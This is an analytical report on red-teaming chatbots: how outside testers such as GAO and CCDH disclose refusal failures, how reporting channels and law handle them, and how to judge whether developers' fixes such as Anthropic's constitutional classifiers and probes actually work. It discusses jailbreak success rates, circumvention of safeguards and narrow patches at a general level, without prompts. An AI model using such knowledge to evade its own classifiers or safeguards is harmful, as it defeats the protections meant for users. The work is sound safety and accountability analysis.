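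GAO withheld the prompts and the specific "recipes" for the attacks from its report, Walsh said, according to FedScoop. In place of some of the original material, GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) contains a re-created timeline with redactions, a modified image and a simulated map. Readers can see what kind of material the chatbots produced, but have to trust GAO and its experts about whether it would work.

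Redaction weakens a finding less when the finding is about whether a chatbot was willing to help. When Gizmodo covered CCDH's test, it removed the names of the materials from ChatGPT's comparison of shrapnel. The edited passage still shows that the chatbot answered the question and offered to make a chart, which is enough to support CCDH's claim about willingness. GAO also claimed that the plans were viable, and it can't safely print the details that would prove this.

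Developers can check findings more easily than readers can because they normally keep records of users' conversations. If a tester identifies the account, the company can read the exchange without anyone publishing it. OpenAI's review of 325 ChatGPT replies shows that at least one company could examine GAO's test in detail. Anthropic, which said it could not verify the findings, may not have received enough information to find the conversations.

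If a tester identifies the account they used, the company can study the tester's habits and recognise them next time, which would spoil a covert retest. One solution is to hand over the old accounts after testing and have different investigators run the retest with new ones.

Readers without the transcript can still learn a good deal from the context of a result. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts (a 50% failure rate) than in 10 million (0.005%). The coalition, an industry group that works against online child exploitation, adds that a company may report more failures because it has become better at finding them. The coalition's members would benefit if the public treated high counts more leniently, but the argument is sound. A tester can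 publish the number of attempts, the product version, the type of account, the dates and the scoring rules without helping attackers much.

### Naming or masking the products

GAO named the four products it tested but labelled their results A to D, so readers can't tell which chatbot produced which plan. Because all four failed, this withholds little from someone deciding whether to trust Grok, but it deprives attackers of a clue about which product to use. It also discourages readers from ranking the products.

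Hiding model names withholds much more information from readers when the results differ, as they did for the two unnamed models that UK AISI compared. The developer of the safer model also gets no public credit for its work.

Results that name the products are more useful to customers, at least for a while. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported which products did worst in CCDH's test and that Claude often included crisis helplines when it refused, which a parent could use when comparing chatbots. Naming products also puts pressure on the companies to respond. However, it requires stronger evidence, because an unlucky sample can unfairly damage a company. Testers should also date the results, because the products may soon change.

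### Why software deadlines are hard to copy

Software security has an established routine for these problems. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the vendor writes a patch, and one or both then publish the details. A public catalogue numbers each flaw so that everyone can refer to the same one. Deadlines stop vendors from stalling. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes 45 days after the first report, and Google's Project Zero team normally gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw.

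A chatbot's failures can be hard to reproduce because they are probabilistic. If a prompt produces a harmful reply on 5% of tries, an engineer who sends it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failure, and may close the report as invalid. The engineer would need to send it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A good report therefore includes the number of times the tester sent the prompt and the number of harmful replies.

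The engineer must also test the same product the red-teamer tested. Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people can reach it through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's software. Longpre and colleagues found that developers want to know the version, the access route and the user's location, but that most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

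A single jailbreak can also work on products from many companies. If a tester notifies one developer and publishes after 90 days, the others have had no time to prepare. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both. Testers have even more people to notify when one company's model runs inside another's product, as OpenAI's does in Snapchat's My AI.

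Finally, a disclosure deadline is meant to get the vendor to fix the flaw, which may not be possible. Developers can make a refusal failure rarer but may not be able to eliminate it, and they can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In these cases, publishing a working method on day 90 might help attackers without leading to a fix. Describing only the general type of weakness, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, is safer but gives other developers less information.

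### Flaw reports and the companies' channels

In 2025, Longpre and a larger group of researchers proposed an AI version of the software industry's routine for reporting flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for testers, broad developer-run disclosure programmes that protect testers from legal action, and shared infrastructure to deliver each report to everyone affected.

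*FLARE-AI* turns part of that proposal into an online form. Its designers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so a refusal failure counts even if nobody has been harmed. The form has up to 30 fields, six of which are required. Testers can use it to send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases, or they can download the report and send it privately.

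The form could save testers a lot of repeated work, but its designers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also warn that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. The form reduces this risk by not storing the reports.

Four of the 12 systems in the survey belong to leading chatbot developers.

| Channel | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Coordination with other organisations |
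|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents | No | No | No |

These channels are not well suited to reporting refusal failures. Three of the four accept reports of "vulnerabilities", a term that security professionals mostly use for software threats, and Google sends reports of content violations elsewhere. OpenAI's content form, which seems the natural place to report a harmful reply from ChatGPT, is the only one of the four with no provision for public disclosure or coordination, so a tester who uses it correctly may still leave other developers uninformed.

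Possessing AI-generated images of child abuse can be a crime even for someone who wants to report them, and few of the surveyed systems come with guidance on this. The Technology Coalition has created a standard template for companies that must report such material to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. Companies can use it to tell investigators that the material came from a test, so that they don't look for a suspect in the usual way. A similar note on reports about violence could keep a developer from treating a tester as a threat.

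### Protection for testers

Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, whatever the user's motive. In 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, also led by Longpre, argued that the fear of lawsuits and account suspensions was discouraging useful research. It asked developers to promise not to sue people for good-faith testing (a legal safe harbour) and to protect them from account bans (a technical safe harbour).

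Developers can easily protect testers they know, as OpenAI did for UK AISI's team, but strangers are harder to protect because their messages look like an attacker's and anyone can claim to be doing research. Registration would let the company tell testers from attackers, but registered testers are no longer covert and may not see the product as ordinary users do. A company could instead restore a suspended account after its owner proves that the work was genuine. This would keep the test covert, although a suspension could still interrupt it.

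The rules for testing chatbots remain unclear even for large companies. Character.AI told WIRED that Meta's secret tests had violated its terms of service. Google said it had not approved the tests but couldn't determine from the available information whether they broke its terms. In 2026 Longpre and colleagues still called safe harbour protections essential and questions about researchers' liability difficult, so companies have not settled the matter since the 2024 appeal.

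### Did the safeguards fail, or did testers circumvent them?

Most readers learn of a finding only through press coverage. According to GAO's report, prompts triggered the safeguards on every platform, and investigators then circumvented them. Walsh said more bluntly in his interview that "those safeguards didn't work." The Stochastic Parrot compared coverage by 11 outlets and found that they differed in which half of the story they put first.

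According to the summary line of Dille's article, the guardrails "failed to prevent" investigators from developing plans. Gliha and Freeman (2026) wrote in their summary in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that investigators "could bypass safeguards". Both are accurate, but "failed" describes the outcome, and a reader might assume that the chatbots put up no resistance. "Bypass" describes the process and may suggest unusual skill, although GAO used common techniques.

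CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* was more misleading, because the full headline added that the platforms had done so "when asked to". This suggests that a plain request was enough, but the investigators succeeded only after their prewritten prompts had failed. CBS News used the Associated Press story and kept its opening sentence, but the AP's own headline was that a watchdog "gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks". ABC News conveyed both parts of the result with the words "despite safeguards".

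None of these headlines made clear that GAO had tested each platform only once. Walsh did mention it, referring to "our single test of each of these companies" when he said the safeguards had failed. But he also told GAO's interviewer that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", which goes further than the results allow. The tests show only that a determined user could defeat the safeguards.

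### What the law requires

Neither European nor Californian law generally requires a company to publish a refusal failure that an outside tester finds. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents, but a test that harms nobody does not normally count as a serious incident.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing within agreed rules. Signatories can normally delay publication by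 no more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that researchers requested in 2024, with a publication deadline like those used for software vulnerabilities. But the code concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. GAO's scenarios, a conventional bomb and a physical attack on the grid, don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

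California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks from a new frontier model, but a developer could truthfully answer that none did. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form. GAO accepted that its investigators' information was not new, so a company could argue that the findings fall outside the law.

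The US framework of June 2026 is voluntary. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports that it would let the government test companies' most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, though the administration had not published full details of how. Officials reportedly told companies that it would not cover open-weight models, whose refusals users can remove. Kumesh Aroomoogan, who runs a compliance company, told PYMNTS that once one bank asks whether a model has been through federal testing, every vendor questionnaire will include the question. If so, customers could make the testing hard to avoid even if the law doesn't require it.

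State legislators are also considering this gap. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. It cites social media as a lesson because companies' voluntary commitments there did little to prevent harm, but it also warns of the risks of adopting untested policies.

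Hassan is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. The committee could ask GAO and the companies for the full conversations and have an independent reviewer examine them in private.

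## Whether developers fix the failures

Companies usually respond to a critical test by saying the product has since improved. This is often true, because the leading chatbots change every few months, but an improved chatbot may still give harmful help when a user rewords the request. A fix is best defined as a change that makes a refusal failure much rarer in the product people use, even for reworded requests, without a large rise in false refusals.

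A failure counts as fixed under this definition if it becomes "much rarer", because developers can seldom rule one out entirely. The reason for the change doesn't matter. If Google replaces the model behind Gemini for commercial reasons and the new one refuses requests that the old one answered, users are safer. But nobody has learned why the old model failed, and the failure may return with the next replacement.

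### Ranking the evidence for a fix

A company's statement that it has fixed a failure is the weakest evidence of a fix. It has some value, because a false statement could embarrass the company or cause legal trouble, but it rarely identifies the change or includes failure rates from before and after.

A developer can retest its own chatbot better than outsiders can, because it can run the old and new versions side by side, send each prompt thousands of times and see which layer stopped it. But the developer also chooses the prompts, grades the replies and decides whether to publish the result.

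An independent retest with the same prompts removes the developer's conflict of interest, but the product may pass only because the developer has trained on those prompts or blocked them. The strongest evidence is an independent retest with new requests of the same kind and difficulty, because the developer can't have prepared for their exact wording.

This ranking applies only if everyone tests with equal care. A company that published failure rates for 5,000 replies, with the model versions and scoring rules, would provide better evidence than a journalist who tried one conversation.

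### The replies to CCDH and GAO

Most of the companies' replies to the two best-known tests are statements.

| Test | Company's response | Evidence of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN | Meta said it took immediate steps to fix the issue | Company statement |
| CCDH and CNN | Microsoft and OpenAI said they had improved their safeguards | Company statement |
| CCDH and CNN | Google reviewed its newer model internally | Company's own retest, with no failure rate |
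| GAO | All four companies said they had improved their models or safeguards | Company statement |
| GAO | OpenAI graded 325 replies from the test | None, because the replies came from the version GAO tested |

Google's review is the only retest in the table. The company told the news agency AFP that its current model "responded appropriately to the vast majority of prompts" and gave no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web offers. CCDH counted public information as help, so Google's standard is more lenient. Some of the old model's replies might also have met that standard, so Google would need to grade both models by the same rules to show an improvement.

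OpenAI graded the answers ChatGPT had already given GAO rather than retesting it, so the review can't show how a newer version would respond. ABC News reports that all four companies told GAO they continually test their systems and update their safeguards. If so, they probably have before-and-after figures they could publish. Under the heading "Promises are not reruns", Brinsa makes the same complaint about the companies' replies to GAO.

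Two later tests give indirect evidence about the improvements that companies announced in March 2026. In April, ChatGPT gave the Mother Jones reporter advice on weapons and tactics. GAO assigned its scenarios that same month and later obtained attack plans from both ChatGPT and Gemini. Neither test repeated CCDH's scripts, and GAO used bypass techniques that CCDH had left out, so the tests can't measure how much the March changes achieved. But they suggest that the changes had not solved the general problem of chatbots helping users plan violence.

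No independent retest using CCDH's scripts or GAO's method is publicly known. A retest by GAO would need more runs than the original, because if its investigators tried a platform once more and failed, the true success rate there could still be as high as 97.5%.

### Kinds of fix

Developers can respond to a failure in several ways. The times in the table are rough estimates, because companies seldom date their fixes.

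| Fix | Likely time | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known pattern | Hours or days | Some innocent messages match the pattern | Misses rewordings |
| Update a filter | Days or weeks | False refusals, and computing for every message | Covers only the subjects in its training |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Expert labour and a new round of testing | May not carry over to altered requests |
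| Replace the model | Months | Development, and disruption for business customers | Can bring back old failures |
| Act on accounts | Minutes or days | Staff time and wrongful suspensions | The user can open another account |

Updating a model can involve many experts. About two months after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped with the work. A developer can write a pattern-matching rule without such a panel, which is one reason it may use such a rule while it prepares something better.

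A quick, narrow fix can prevent more harm than a thorough one that arrives late. For example, a chatbot that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and answers 40% of them would give 36,000 harmful replies over 90 days. A filter added after three days that cut the rate to 10% would reduce the total to 9,900. Retraining that took 60 days and cut the rate to 5% would reduce it only to 25,500. Doing both would reduce it to 8,400.

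The calculation assumes that users don't adapt. If they learn to reword their requests, the filter will become less effective and the developer will have to keep updating it. GAO concluded in 2025 that AI safeguards "require continuous development", so developers have to maintain a fix after they announce it.

### Filters trained on written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced filters meant to be easier to update. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules describing which content is harmful and which is allowed. A language model uses the rules to generate many training examples, and the developer adds altered versions of these and a large stock of harmless text. The developer then trains one classifier to check users' requests and another to check replies as the chatbot writes them. When a new danger appears,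 the developer can revise the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

In Anthropic's automated test, 86% of generated jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. But the classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that these drawbacks made the system less practical to deploy.

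In the newer work from Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues also found a structural weakness in the original design. A filter that reads only the reply can miss harmful content whose meaning depends on the request. They therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. It took about 50% more computation than the two separate filters, so they added a less demanding filter that checks all traffic first and passes about a tenth of it to the more accurate one. Because the first filter doesn't refuse anything itself, it can be set to flag exchanges on weaker evidence.

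Paid outside testers attacked each version, trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows how many methods got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Test messages | Jailbreaks per million messages | Computing cost, with the original as 1 |
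|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.3 |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the original rate, 226,000 messages would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so the two observed could be luck. The two newer versions together had seven in 795,000 messages, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out chance. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed for the last one.

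The time testers needed is also evidence of improvement. Testers found four methods that got all eight questions answered despite the original filters, after an average of 27 hours' work. They found only one that did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No participant in the reward programme found one for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. A developer relying on the programme alone would have overestimated the system's strength.

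The final design adds a probe, a small detector that reads the chatbot's internal activity while it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model has already done most of it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system uses one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier does. That is about 4% of what the original filters used, so if those added 23% to the computing needed to run the chatbot, the new system would add about 1%.

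In a trial that scored real traffic without blocking it, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, in which case the false refusal rate would be lower. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

The developer ran these tests itself, but it used human attackers who kept inventing new methods, which is a harder test than a fixed list of old prompts. It also reported cost and false refusals in unusual detail.

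The main limitation of the classifiers in these tests is that they covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which leaves out both of GAO's scenarios and nearly all of CCDH's. Anthropic could write rules about guns and conventional explosives, but hunters, novelists and people discussing the news use much of the same vocabulary as attackers, so a filter for those subjects would probably cause more false refusals than one for nerve agents.

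### What a sound retest looks like

Testers need to retest with unseen variants of the published prompts to tell whether a fix is a general improvement or a narrow patch. For example, they might send 100 published prompts and 100 unseen variants to a chatbot before and after its developer announces a fix.

| Prompts | Failures before | Failures after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 published prompts | 40 | 5 | 35 points |
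| 100 unseen variants | 40 | 32 | 8 points |

The developer's patch cut the failure rate on the published prompts by 35 percentage points, removing seven-eighths of the failures. On requests the developer hadn't seen, the rate fell by only 8 points, so most of the improvement is limited to the published wording. Users who write their own requests still get harmful help about a third of the time.

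The variants may not have improved at all, because with 100 variants tested per version, the 95% margin of error for the 8-point change is about 13 points. Testers would need about 560 variants per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 40% to 32%. The conclusion that the patch is narrow is safer, because the 27-point difference between the two improvements is larger than its margin of error of about 17 points.

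The testers also need results for the variants from the old version, which they can't get once the developer withdraws it. They should write all 200 prompts at the start, divide them at random so that both halves are equally hard, and test both. They can then give one half to the developer and keep the other.

Because the developer stores every conversation, testers should send the private half of the prompts from accounts they never disclose. They can also write a few new variants for the retest, although these will have no earlier results to compare with.

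Everything else in the retest should stay the same, including the subscription plan, the number of tries and the grading rules. Graders should not know which version produced a reply, since someone who expects an improvement may read borderline answers more generously. The retest should also include harmless requests on the same subjects, in case the developer has only made the chatbot more cautious about everything.

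A chatbot may also improve between tests for reasons unrelated to the report. To check this, testers can retest a subject they never mentioned to the developer. If failures on that subject fall as much as on the reported ones, a general update is a more likely cause than a response to the findings.

It also matters whether the developer changed the model or the app around it. An extra filter in ChatGPT may do nothing for a business that uses the same model through the programming interface. The technical brief for the Canadian audit of online harms, by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), describes a test that can separate the two. The researchers attacked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both as bare models and as consumer apps, and treated the difference in results as the protection the app adds. Overall, 145 of 420 multi-turn attacks succeeded (about 35%). If the researchers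 repeated the audit on newer versions, they could tell whether any improvement came from the model or from the safeguards around it.

### The same test on successive versions

Testers can learn something about fixes without a formal retest by giving the same prompts to an old model and its successor. People usually expect the new model to do better. When it does worse, engineers call the change a regression.

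The best-known regression appeared in CCDH's October 2025 comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Futurism reports that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies to the 120 prompts and GPT-4o gave 52. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the prompts covered self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. They did not cover violence.

Both models received the same prompts, so their replies can be compared prompt by prompt, which is a more sensitive test than treating them as independent samples. A difference of 11 would be well within the range of chance for independent samples. In the prompt-by-prompt comparison, it would be statistically significant if GPT-4o failed on no more than seven prompts that GPT-5 handled safely. CCDH could settle the question by publishing how many prompts the models differed on.

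An earlier CCDH result is another reason for caution. PBS reported in August 2025, just before GPT-5's release, that the group had classified more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT replies as dangerous. GPT-4o's rate in October was lower, at 43%, so the choice of prompts and test conditions may affect the results about as much as the change of model.

CCDH blamed the regression on OpenAI's new training approach, "safe completions", which it argued prevents unsafe replies less well than the older system of refusals, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The examples fit this explanation. GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note, while GPT-5 offered to help with one "in a safe and creative way". A model trained to look for a safe version of each request will sometimes choose one that outsiders consider harmful. But GPT-5 differed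 from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training approach.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect improvements it had made in early October. It later reported that, in its own retest, its 3 October update had reduced replies that fell short of its standards on mental and emotional distress by 65% to 80%. That range is specific enough for outsiders to check. If the same reduction applied to CCDH's prompts, the 63 harmful replies would fall to between 13 and 22. No independent retest of the updated model with those prompts is publicly known. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so a retest now would reveal little about that update.

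Other comparisons give mixed results. Intelligibberish's *Newer AI Models Are Becoming Less Safe, Not More* (2026), a blog post, summarises a study in which attack success rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, but fell modestly in newer versions of Pixtral and Qwen. The post suggests that developers trade safety for capability. That can't be a general rule, because in Cisco's tests Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed much less often than Nova Lite, both on single prompts and in conversations.

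Naik (2026), in *Responsible AI Model Evaluations*, reports a longer series of results, but its title and summary overstate what its method can support. Naik, who published the study independently, describes it as lasting nine weeks, but its nine runs took place over six weeks, from 10 April to 22 May 2026. Each run drew 400 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per model from a public collection. Pattern-matching software and Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, graded the replies.

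Each run used a new sample of prompts, so the weekly changes do not reliably show whether any model improved. On 14 April the failure rates of all four models tested from the start fell by between 3 and 5 percentage points. Ten days later all four rose by about 3 points from the previous run. Two of the models came from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The companies are unlikely to have fixed and then broken their models at the same time, so the changes more likely came from easier and harder samples. Naik also does not report that the developers were told about the failures, so even a lasting fall would not have shown that they had responded to them.

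Comparing two versions within the same runs avoids much of this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 was added to the study on 24 April and had a lower failure rate than Opus 4.6 in each of the five remaining runs, averaging 4.0% compared with 6.1%. With 2,000 harmful prompts per model, the difference is probably too large to be chance.

Naik's test of longer conversations gave the opposite result. Over ten hostile messages, Opus 4.7's safeguards weakened more on average than any other model's, while Opus 4.6 became slightly more cautious. That test used only about 20 prompts per run, so it is much less reliable. Still, a new version can improve on single messages and regress in conversations, and a developer that checked only single messages would miss the regression.

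### How long known jailbreaks keep working

A jailbreak that the developer had already blocked can also work again in a later model. OpenAI repeats old attacks on new models to catch these regressions, just as software developers routinely rerun old tests. Outsiders could do the same by keeping a private collection of jailbreaks and trying them on every release. They would then know how long each one worked and whether it returned after being blocked.

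Whether developers fix the failures will differ between products. The expert UK AISI timed could use a public attack on one leading model, but had to invent a new one for a model released six months later. FAR.AI, however, found that in 2026 altered requests still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time. A jailbreak that one company has blocked may therefore still work on its competitors' models, and it can work indefinitely on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

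It is also hard to say exactly when a jailbreak stops working, because an attacker who keeps trying may still get through even if the developer blocks 99% of attempts. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the developer has blocked the method, and testers should report a success rate for each version of the chatbot instead of marking the jailbreak as "working" or "patched".

### Fixes before and after release

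A developer that learns of a failure before release can correct it before the public sees it, and can delay the launch to give testers time to check the correction. UK AISI's repeated attacks on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 are the closest public example of an independent retest with unseen variants. The safeguards improved, but OpenAI didn't say how much of the improvement was in place when it launched GPT-5.

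Anthropic has also said that it patched weaknesses found by CAISI. In May 2026, eight months after that announcement, *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* (Rozen and Godoy) still attributed this claim to the company. NIST has confirmed in general terms that the work led to improvements, but no failure rates from before and after the patches are publicly known.

After release, developers can learn from real conversations and find failures that no tester thought of. They can change an app they run themselves without asking users to install anything. But the public remains exposed to a failure until the developer fixes it, and some customers may not get the fix at all. A business that built its product on a particular model version may keep using it for months, because a new version could change how the product behaves. The developer can then truthfully announce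 that its current model refuses a request, while the old one still answers it in another company's app.

Public testing may also influence which failures developers fix first. A company has a strong commercial reason to correct the examples that journalists quote, and these are also the easiest to correct narrowly. If testers always publish all their prompts and never return with new ones, a developer can earn a good reputation by fixing only what appeared in the news. Developers would have more reason to make broader fixes if testers credibly promised to retest later with private variants.
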